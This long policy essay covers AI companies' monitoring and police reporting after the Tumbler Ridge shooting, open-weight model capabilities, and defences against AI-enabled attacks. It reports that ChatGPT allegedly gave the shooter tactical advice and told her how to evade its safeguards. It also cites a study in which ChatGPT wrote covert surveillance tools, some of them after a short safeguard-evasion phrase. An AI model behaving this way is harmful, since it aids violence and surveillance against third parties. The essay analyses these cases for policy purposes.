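All five cases involved working scientists, so they are weak evidence about lone novices. Anthropic suggests that people who openly state a harmful aim tend to be unsophisticated, and that its safeguards would probably stop them. Skilled users whose requests look like ordinary science are a harder problem, because a classifier cannot detect their intentions. Anthropic therefore concludes that it should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has verified, which would give biologists better answers but end their anonymity. It also wants companies to retain enough data to detect misuse.

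### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. Police found her dead in the school. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

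OpenAI had known about one of her accounts since June 2025. Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described what happened in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". The conversations had described scenarios involving gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic. The Peak, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that several employees had urged senior leaders to alert the police.

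She got around the ban by using a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that the company had contacted them after the attack, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

In September the US magazine *Mother Jones* published what it said were parts of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. According to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026), the magazine reported that ChatGPT had given her tactical advice and told her how to get around its safeguards. The magazine did not disclose its sources, and OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment. OpenAI has since lost a bid to keep the logs secret, Global News reports, so others may be able to check the magazine's account. If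 it is accurate, OpenAI failed both to refuse dangerous requests and to report the person making them.

Nobody knows whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. The police would have had almost eight months to act, but they would also have needed grounds to do so, which the FBI lacked in the Orlando case. British Columbia's chief coroner has ordered an inquest, which will examine the role of AI, how the attacker got her weapons and whether mental health services were available, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

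### What changed afterwards

OpenAI used to say that it might report "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. The risk must still be imminent and credible, but reviewers can now conclude that it is even if the user has not mentioned a target, method or time. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025.

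Research on leakage supports this change. In the Secret Service study, most attackers who had made worrying statements had not threatened the people they attacked, and few had mentioned a time. A rule that requires such details will miss most attackers, but removing the requirement will include many more people who are only angry or writing fiction.

OpenAI began revising its criteria several months before O'Leary's letter, and so before the shooting. The letter does not mention rechecking accounts the company had already banned under the old criteria. This precaution would take relatively little work, because reviewers have already read those conversations.

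OpenAI also promised Canada that it would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who return, and regularly review how sensitive its automated systems should be. In October 2026 it announced further limits, described in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, and answer more cautiously if recent chats contain warning signs. OpenAI also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which someone is fixating on violence.

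Canadian ministers considered going further and asked an expert panel whether the law should require AI companies to report imminent threats of violence to the authorities, according to The Logic. In June the Government of Canada (2026) introduced an online safety bill that covers chatbots as well as social media. The bill would impose a duty to act responsibly and require protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Such a protocol could mean anything from displaying a helpline number to calling the police.

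British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the bill fell short of what the province wanted. After the *Mother Jones* article, she also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held accountable. Prime Minister Mark Carney then said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant the existing bill or a new one (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

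The courts may change companies' behaviour sooner. The families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April, and people who were present at the shooting filed another 30 complaints in September, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The plaintiffs accuse the company of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the attack. The government of British Columbia is suing too. If such claims succeed, a company could owe large sums for each attacker it fails to report, while somebody it reports by mistake may never find out, and so never sue. That would encourage companies to report more people on weaker evidence.

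### How many users they report

OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. The table compares this with OpenAI's other published figures, which *Trust & transparency* gives for January to June.

| Type of report or request | Total | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's referrals to law enforcement (July to September) | Over 200 | Over 67 |
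| OpenAI's reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation | 126,597 | About 21,100 |
| Government requests for user data other than content | 620 | 103 |
| Government requests for content | 146 | 24 |
| Emergency government requests | 28 | 5 |

OpenAI reports suspected child exploitation about 300 times as often as it refers cases to law enforcement. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of, and software can recognise known images by comparing their digital fingerprints. Nothing similar exists for violent intent, which a reviewer has to infer from what somebody wrote.

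OpenAI does not say what its more than 200 referrals were about or what came of them. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company also gave no baseline for comparison. To judge the system, outsiders would need to know how many users the software flagged, how many the reviewers cleared or banned, and how many of those reported were planning violence. OpenAI plans to publish regular safety reports from early 2027, which could include some of these figures.

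AI companies probably report only a small fraction of the users their software flags to the police. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. If it has 500 million and the software wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of them in three months, reviewers would have 500,000 innocent people's conversations to read. At ten minutes each, this would take about 160 full-time reviewers and cost $4.2 million at $50 an hour, which a large company can easily afford. If the reviewers referred 200 people to the police, that would be one for every 2,500 people wrongly flagged.

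Anthropic says in its September report that it bans the accounts it links to an operation, uses what it learns to improve its safeguards, and shares information with authorities and other companies "where appropriate". That phrase lets the company decide when to involve the authorities, which makes its practice harder to compare with OpenAI's. OpenAI's standard is more specific, but it still depends on what reviewers consider imminent and credible.

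Companies also answer police requests for user data. Under its current policy, OpenAI (2026) gives governments this data only in response to a valid legal demand, or if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury.

### Refusing requests and reporting people

Monitoring requests for dangerous help avoids much of the base-rate problem, because few people ask for detailed help with a dangerous pathogen. Mistakes also do less harm, because a scientist whom the software wrongly blocks goes without an answer but does not lose their freedom. The company can refuse without deciding whether the user is a scientist, a novelist or an attacker. If refusals kept most would-be attackers from getting expert help, governments would have less reason to read everyone's messages.

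This argument works best for biological weapons, which require knowledge that few people have. Someone planning a shooting needs much less help, so a chatbot company can do more to prevent shootings by reporting what attackers reveal than by refusing requests alone.

Private companies currently decide which of their users' threats to report to the police. There is a good case for reporting, since a company lacks the loyalty that can keep friends and relatives quiet. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* urges Canada to regulate chatbots immediately, citing the Tumbler Ridge attacker, whose conversations OpenAI's systems had flagged several times.

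Critics worry about how reporting would affect other users. People tell chatbots things they would never post publicly, and The Logic calls this content much more intimate than what earlier versions of Canada's bill covered. When ministers were considering whether to press companies to report more, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) opposed using the Online Harms Act to regulate chatbots in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way*. The new bill exempts private messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Cheng. It would therefore cover a violent thought confided to a chatbot but not the same thought confided to a friend on Signal.

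Reporting could also give the police information they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The Fourth Amendment restricts the US government, not a company that searches its own records on its own initiative. The lower a company's threshold for reporting, the more private conversations reach the police without a judge's involvement. The risk of being reported may also stop some people who are frightened by their own violent thoughts from discussing them with a chatbot that could have directed them to help.

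Anthropic argues that companies like itself will increasingly see threats that governments cannot, and that this information could help with policy and, in extreme cases, law enforcement. It can also expose governments. In the same September report, the company says it banned an Iranian account that had used Claude to help design a domestic surveillance system combining number-plate recognition with identifiers intercepted from mobile phones. But a company that can detect such projects also holds many private conversations, which its own government may want to search.

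Monitoring may push dangerous users elsewhere, as the case of the platform that rerouted its biology questions shows. A ban can do the same, and the company can then no longer see what the person does unless they return and it recognises them, which OpenAI did not do with the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

Refusals can still help if the model users turn to instead is weaker, as it was for the bird flu researcher. Reporting is easier to evade, because once a would-be attacker moves to a service that does not monitor its users, or to a model on their own computer, the original company has nothing more to report, however weak the new model is.

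## Why attack help spreads while monitoring power stays concentrated

Someone planning an attack can get help from one capable AI model, and anyone can download such a model. To monitor a population, a government also needs access to people's messages, movements or conversations, enough computing capacity to process them, and the legal power to question, search or arrest the people the system flags. States can have all of these, while a few large companies have the data and the computers but not the power to arrest.

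The two tasks also differ in scale. In a government test described below, each attempt at a simulated attack on a company's network could use up to 100 million tokens. Processing all the text that Americans send and receive in a year would take about 2.5 quadrillion tokens, 25 million times as many.

Computing capacity is itself concentrated. The US has received 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a research institute's newsletter. This concentration matters most for monitoring continuous video. Reading the messages of 10 million people would cost only about $7 million a year, which many companies and even some criminal groups could afford, but they mostly lack access to the messages and the power to act on what they find.

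### Why numbers matter for destruction and strength for control

Amodei worries most about small actors causing destruction and large actors seizing power, and he explains why in a footnote to his essay. To seize power, an actor has to overcome everyone else, so the most dangerous actors are those who are already powerful or have the best AI. Destruction takes much less strength if attacks are far easier to carry out than to defend against. Society then has to stop every possible attacker, most of whom are small actors.

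Giving everybody the same model therefore affects the two dangers differently. If 1,000 people each have an independent 0.1 per cent chance of carrying out a devastating attack, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. But if a government and its citizens all have the same model, the government's advantage comes from having the citizens' data and a police force, not from the model itself.

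The argument about destruction depends on attackers having the easier task, which Amodei thinks is truer of biology than of cyberattacks.

### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's test score and finding when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI, which publishes *The Epoch Brief*, uses its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

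Two other comparisons cover hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tests models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of cyber ability.

| What the researchers compared | Open-weight model | How far it trailed |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall, from China | 93 days |
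| General ability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo, the best from the US | 177 days |
| General ability, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | The best available at each time | 4 months |
| Length of task, September 2026 (Mozilla) | Open-weight models in general | About 4.4 months |
| Hacking, July 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

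AISI had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed by mid-2026. Barry's later figure does not show further narrowing, although it comes from a different test. All these comparisons leave out unreleased closed models, so open-weight models are further behind the best existing models than the table shows.

A model that is only a few months behind in general ability can still be much weaker at hacking. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in general ability when its developer published it. But when the British and American governments' AI testing bodies assessed its hacking ability in July, it scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top US models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). One test in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment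 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

The evidence on biology is less precise. The safety organisation SaferAI found GLM-5.2 a few months behind two leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks SaferAI gave it. But the laboratory trial of novices showed that a model that does well on written biology tasks may still be little help with laboratory work.

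SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compares how 52 models respond to 542 biology prompts. Experts judged that models should refuse 398 of these prompts when they come from the general public. The most cautious model refused almost all of the 398, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Training open-weight models to refuse more often would not help much, because people with a model's files can often undo the training easily.

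### What a few months' delay is worth

Classifiers, account bans and reports to the police work only while a company runs the model on its own servers. A developer cannot take back an open-weight model after publishing it.

Safeguards on company servers therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability by roughly as long as unguarded models lag behind guarded ones. If a guarded model became able to guide a novice through making a pathogen in January, an unguarded one might follow between April and August. AISI describes this period as time for defenders to prepare. A few months may be enough to repair a software flaw, but most biological defences take longer to build.

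Price is not a major obstacle for attackers. AISI estimates that an attempt at one of its simulated attacks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models, and about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 stalled at about step 11 on average, even though nobody was defending the network, so the $46 paid for help with only part of an attack.

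Its successor, GLM-5.3, went further. In a controlled test, it built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, Bogaart and colleagues report. It identified the flaws by analyzing fixes that had not yet reached users.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who defends open models, thinks many people exaggerated the danger. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) judges that GLM-5.3 reached the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He points out that a hacker with the Firefox attack would still have to get victims to visit a malicious website.

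Soon afterwards, many serious software flaws came to light. At the end of October, Lambert said he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and he doubted that "fine" was the right word for what was coming. His argument also applies only to hacking, where damage is easier to repair than in biology.

US policymakers debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. A ban could not have recalled the copies people already had, and the leading open-weight model comes from China.

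### The strongest abilities start with a few companies

Some attack abilities are highly concentrated when they first appear. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), they will not publish their methods.

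The Record reported that month that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, and both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

For now, only a few researchers and officials know how to exploit the weaknesses, but that may change. Two companies made such discoveries independently within months of each other, so a third could too, and the statement warns that "American labs are not the only research labs". Independent discovery would also defeat secrecy in Bostrom's example of the easily made nuclear weapon, but people can at least replace vulnerable cryptography.

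A break in encryption could also increase monitoring power. The companies have not said whether the weaknesses would let anyone read private messages. If they do, governments that already intercept large amounts of encrypted traffic would benefit most, since an ordinary criminal has little of it to decrypt. New encryption protects future messages but not copies an agency has already stored.

### Surveillance help spreads too

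Chatbots also help people watch each other. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* tested ChatGPT from March to May 2026 and found that it helped with 33 of 55 direct requests. When the other 22 were repeated with a short phrase meant to get around the safeguards, ChatGPT helped with 8 of them. It also helped with 40 of another 55 requests that used disguises such as a fictional story or a claim of official authority.

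It helped with all four direct requests for systems that combined several kinds of surveillance, and with six of the seven about infrastructure, such as the hardware for recognising faces from 500 cameras at once. In response to another request, it wrote a program that silently records Telegram groups and ranks their most influential members. It helped least often with plans for systems that would monitor people with little human involvement (two of seven direct requests).

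These figures do not measure how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. The researchers chose requests to find out what kinds of help it might give, and included some that could be ordinary technical work. They also tested only one chatbot. But some governments do seek this kind of help. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts it linked to China that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for finding human rights demonstrations on social media.

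AI help with surveillance is more useful to people who already have some data and some power over others. A design for a 500-camera system is of little use to someone without the cameras. One of the disguised requests produced a program that searches a company's network traffic for talk of forming a union and alerts the managers. An employer owns the network and can dismiss the people the program identifies, so it needs neither a data broker nor a police force. A small police department or a controlling partner may be in a similar position.

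The ability to monitor *everyone* therefore stays concentrated, while the ability to monitor particular people is spreading quickly. That spread does little to prevent mass attacks, because an employer or partner sees only a few people and usually isn't looking for terrorists.

### Careful plotters are the hardest to monitor

Most people use whatever phone and messaging service is convenient and have no reason to hide, but somebody planning a serious crime has a strong reason to reveal as little as possible. A monitoring system could therefore cover nearly all of the population and still miss many of the people it is meant to find.

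Suppose the screening system in the earlier example flags 90 per cent of the plotters whose messages it can read, but can read the messages of only half of them. Its sensitivity falls to 45 per cent, so it flags about 112 of the country's 250 plotters instead of 225. It still flags about 250,000 innocent people, so the number of innocent people flagged for each plotter flagged doubles to about 2,200. Collecting more data on everybody else would not help.

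Amodei observes that capable attackers tend to be hard to catch, as Kaczynski was, but novices who rely on AI may be more careless. Even Zazi, who had terrorist training, sent an incriminating email. Monitoring could work better against AI-assisted novices than it did against past experts, at least until the novices also use AI to plan how to avoid detection.

The police would then mostly catch the careless plotters, which would be little comfort if a single careful one could kill millions.

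### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Even a state with plenty of data may depend on a private company for the best AI to analyse it. This gives the company some influence over how the state uses the AI, as a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed.

Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks, where agencies use them for tasks such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. Its contracts had never covered using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use" of the models, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

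It threatened to stop using Anthropic's models if the company refused. It also threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which Amodei says the government had never done to an American company, or to force it to remove the limits under the Defense Production Act. That law gives the government powers over private industry for national defence. Amodei called the last two threats contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated its model as essential to national security. He refused the demand on 26 February.

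Amodei agreed with the Pentagon that it makes military decisions and may choose other suppliers, and he supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. He objected that much domestic surveillance is lawful only because legislators have not yet responded to what AI can do with, for example, the location and browsing records that agencies buy. The Pentagon argued that it should be free to do whatever the law allows. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Axios that it was "completely reasonable" for the Pentagon to want full control of its capabilities within the law.

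OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Axios reported at the time that the deal did not explicitly prohibit using AI to analyse commercial data about Americans.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert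 Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.

To enforce a limit on surveillance, a supplier needs some control over how its model behaves after the sale. Under the majority's reasoning, the government can now cite that control as a reason to exclude the supplier.

### Is a supplier's refusal a dependable check?

A company's refusal prevents surveillance only if the government cannot get a good enough model elsewhere. Suppose four companies have suitable models, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all four refuse is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. In reality the decisions are not independent, because a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic has a stronger reason to agree.

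The government could also run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no supplier could refuse its requests or see what the model was doing. The lag of three to seven months matters little here, because small, cheap models can already read people's messages. A supplier's refusal would delay a government longer if it needed abilities that only the strongest closed models have, such as finding new ways into well-defended computer systems.

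Anthropic's limit also didn't cover all surveillance. The company reportedly would have let the NSA use its models on foreign intelligence intercepts, which include some messages to and from Americans. And a company can drop its own limits, for instance under new management or when it needs money.

Still, the refusal drew public attention to a demand that might otherwise have stayed in private contract negotiations, and to how few laws restrict what the government can do with AI.

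### Is it a legitimate one?

Anthropic's executives are unelected, and a company that can veto one lawful government programme might later veto another for worse reasons. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios that neither the Pentagon nor a company should make these decisions in a democracy. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who considers the department's existing AI policy sufficient, thought the dispute was much more about personalities and politics than real policy disagreement. He noted that Anthropic was willing to help the Pentagon develop models for autonomous weapons.

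The objection is weaker against a company that declines to sell a product than against one that interferes with it after the sale. Anthropic stated its limits openly and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, so the government could still pursue the same policy, much as it could if an individual engineer declined to work on a project. A secret restriction in a model that soldiers already relied on would be much harder to defend.

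Even a legitimate refusal binds only the company that makes it. If Congress prohibited mass surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using purchased data, the law would apply to the Pentagon whichever model it used, even an open-weight one with no supplier to object.

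## Whether protection without surveillance can be enough

A law against mass surveillance would not stop anyone from attempting mass murder, so its supporters need another way to protect people. One way is to make attacks fail or do little damage, whoever attempts them. The best-known version of this approach is d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, has promoted since 2023. It calls for speeding up technologies that protect people without giving more power to a central authority.

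### Why Buterin wants defences without a central authority

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin observes that groups without a central authority find it hard to punish harmful behaviour fairly, and their attempts can end in mob justice. With good defences, they need to punish people less often. If computers are secure, governments have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers, and if vaccines arrive quickly, nobody needs to pursue people for spreading disease. He admits that defence doesn't work for every danger, since nobody wants to live in a world where everyone has to wear body armour.

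Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, objects to Bostrom's "freedom tags" mainly on the grounds that central authorities are often a source of danger themselves. He cites the Covid pandemic, which he thinks government-funded research may have caused, and the World Health Organization's failure for years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The pandemic's origin is still disputed, but the WHO example shows how one authority's mistake can affect everyone at once.

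Later that year, *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) called for defences that "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves". The second approach would require a single dominant power that watches everybody, which Buterin considers unworkable in a world of rival states. A powerful AI could also take over such a system and use it to attack. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discussed a related idea, "sanctuary technology", which provides safety without taking away individual freedom.

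Buterin does accept one strong central control. If legal liability for harm is not enough, he would like the world to be able to cut its AI computing capacity by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, to gain time. Industrial AI chips could stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week. This would restrict data centres but not laptops, so it would not stop someone who already had a dangerous open-weight model at home.

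### How defences change the required interception rate

In the earlier example with eight attempts at mass destruction a year, the authorities had to stop 99.87 per cent of them to keep the ten-year risk below 10 per cent, or fewer if some attempts would fail anyway. Let *r* be the share of attempts they stop and *q* the share of the rest that become catastrophes. Over 80 attempts:

*P(no catastrophe in ten years) = (1 − (1 − r)q)⁸⁰*

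For this to be above 0.9, (1 − *r*)*q* must be below about 0.00132. If defences cut *q* from 1 to 0.1, the authorities can miss one attempt in 76 instead of one in 760.

The table also shows what happens if the authorities stop only 81 per cent of attempts, the sensitivity of the two-check system that flagged about 12 innocent people for each plotter.

| Cut in the share of attempts that become catastrophes | Share the authorities must stop | Chance of a catastrophe in ten years if they stop 81% | Chance if they stop none |
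|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.87% | Almost 100% | 100% |
| Tenfold | 98.7% | 78% | 99.98% |
| Hundredfold | 87% | 14% | 55% |
| Thousandfold | 0% | 1.5% | 8% |

Cutting the share tenfold helps little, because surveillance would still have to stop 98.7 per cent of attempts, far more than any programme has been shown to stop. A hundredfold cut would make a mediocre screening system useful. Defences would have to cut the share about 760-fold to make interception unnecessary.

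Defences have one large advantage that the table leaves out. An air filter or a software repair works without identifying the attacker, so it produces no list of innocent suspects. Air filters also protect people from ordinary diseases, and software repairs protect them from ordinary criminals, so the money is not wasted if no attack ever comes.

### Stopping a pathogen from spreading

A disease's reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if *R* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

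Buterin guesses that several defences together could cut the *R* of airborne diseases by a factor of 10 to 20. He suggests a factor of 4 from cleaner air, 3 from people learning immediately that they are infected and should stay at home, and 1.5 from strengthening the immune system in the airways, for a combined factor of 18. Measles has an *R* of about 15 in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold cut would lower it to 0.83. The *R* of the original Covid virus would fall from about 3 to 0.17. Each person infected in the attack itself would then lead to 1/(1 − *R*) infections in total, or 6 for measles and 1.2 for Covid.

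These figures do not directly measure *q*. An attacker could infect thousands of people in one place, or use a non-contagious agent such as anthrax. The 18-fold cut also assumes that the defences are everywhere. If they covered only half of the contacts through which people infect each other, the *R* of Covid would fall to about 1.6, and the disease would keep spreading. Coverage would have to exceed 71 per cent to stop Covid and 99 per cent to stop measles.

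**Cleaner air.** Ventilation replaces the air in a room, filters remove particles from it, and far-ultraviolet light (far-UVC) inactivates microbes in it. Far-UVC barely penetrates the skin or eyes, so the lamps can stay on in occupied rooms. Engineers measure all three methods in air changes per hour. In a well-mixed room, doubling the air changes roughly halves the concentration of a pathogen, so a fourfold improvement might mean going from 1.5 changes per hour to 6. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has recommended at least 5 since 2023.

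In 2022 Eadie and colleagues tested five far-UVC lamps in a room-sized chamber with three air changes an hour. The lamps cut airborne bacteria by 98.4 per cent, as much as another 184 air changes an hour would have. Results in ordinary rooms could be worse, since two people talking face to face can infect each other before the light has time to work. The lamps also produce some ozone, and few buildings have them.

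Suppose equipping a room costs $1,000, the equipment lasts five years, and ten people regularly use each room. If everyone regularly uses five rooms, clean air costs $100 per person per year. That is less than the US$140 Bostrom had in mind for surveillance, but well over 100 times what it costs to have a small AI model read someone's messages.

**Early detection.** The usual PCR tests copy a genetic sequence that the laboratory already knows, so they cannot find an unknown virus. Sequencing reads whatever genetic material a sample contains, and software can then look for sequences that are rapidly becoming more common. A sewage works mixes the waste of thousands of people, so testing there can show that a virus is spreading in a city without identifying who has it. People have less privacy if officials sample single buildings. Many cities began testing their sewage during the Covid pandemic,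 but mostly for known viruses.

If infections double every three days, an alarm that comes two weeks earlier finds an outbreak about 25 times smaller.

**Vaccines and masks.** The first mRNA vaccine was authorised in 2020, about 11 months after the Covid virus's genetic sequence was published. Buterin would like people to be able to make a vaccine locally and spray it into their own noses within a month of a pandemic starting. If infections doubled every three days, they would grow about a thousandfold in that month, so even his target depends on something else slowing the disease first. A well-fitting N95 mask filters out at least 95 per cent of airborne particles, and governments can stockpile masks without knowing which pathogen is coming.

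Amodei supports all these defences. He also wants the law to require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, which could stop an attack before there is anything to release. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. The federal government did not require screening when he wrote in January 2026.

Even so, Amodei expects defence to lag behind attack in biology for now, though he accepts that future technology could shift the balance towards defence. His reason is that a pathogen spreads by itself and people rarely organise the response fast enough. This is a strong argument against relying on vaccines, but a weaker one against filters and lamps, which start working before anybody knows about the attack. But somebody has to install them in most shared rooms beforehand, which also takes organisation.

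### Repairing software before attackers find the flaws

Buterin thinks that defenders will eventually have a large advantage in software. Developers can run an AI bug-finder on new code before releasing it, which leaves little for an attacker with an equally good bug-finder to find. They can also use formal verification to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Buterin expects some flaws to remain because people struggle to specify exactly what they want and companies will still spend less on securing unimportant programs.

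Part of his evidence is a trend in the number of bugs per thousand lines of code, but he took it from an AI-compiled survey, so it deserves little weight. He gives a better example in *My techno-optimism*. Anyone who can hack into cryptocurrency wallets can steal from them anonymously, yet most of the hundreds of billions of dollars in those wallets has not been stolen in over a decade. But cryptocurrency owners have an unusually strong reason to protect their holdings, and a hospital with old equipment may have neither the money nor the staff to protect its systems as well.

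A 2025 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested whether AI could both find and repair software flaws. In the final, the competing systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws. The average task cost about $152. AI models have since become much better at this work, but attackers also have access to better models.

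Getting repairs installed is the harder problem. As described earlier, an open-weight model built working attacks on Firefox by studying repairs that had not yet reached users. A published repair can therefore help attackers until users install it. Verified code can also depend on mathematics that turns out to be weak, as with the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026.

### Will anyone build the defences in time?

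Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, the AI takeover scenario that Buterin criticised. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agrees that protecting potential victims is better than hunting attackers where it is possible. But he argues that societies hunt murderers because giving everybody body armour would not be feasible, so he would decide case by case. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, objected in the same discussion that people rarely build defences beforehand, and pointed out that even Covid did not lead to massive investment in them.

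Buterin answers the worry about time by arguing that if the strongest AI could cover fields with factories by 2030, as the scenario assumes, the second-strongest could fit filters and lamps in buildings. This is a fair reply to a story about superhuman AI, but it does not help much if someone uses an AI model to make a pathogen while builders still install filters by hand.

Nielsen gives an economic reason for expecting too little defence. Someone who pays for clean air in a railway station mostly protects strangers, so the market provides less of this protection than society needs. He thinks neither Buterin nor Bostrom has solved this problem, and suggests taxing AI companies for the harm they cause. Buterin has since proposed making the owners of computers and other equipment liable if an AI takes over that equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. That would encourage owners to secure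 their equipment, but it would give a station owner no reason to buy air filters.

Nielsen also worries that solving the problems of technology with more technology shifts power to the people who build it. If a few companies supplied the AI that finds software flaws and designs vaccines, the defences would be less decentralised than Buterin wants.

### Dangers that the defences do not cover

Bostrom objects that a specific defence covers only some dangers. Air filters and software repairs would not protect against the easily made nuclear bomb in his example, whereas preventive policing could in principle stop any kind of attack that takes preparation.

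Attackers can also switch to methods that the defences do not cover. Suppose five of the eight yearly attempts are biological, and defences make those a hundred times less likely to succeed but do not affect the other three. The average share that succeeds falls only from 100 to 38 per cent, and the authorities still have to stop 99.65 per cent of attempts.

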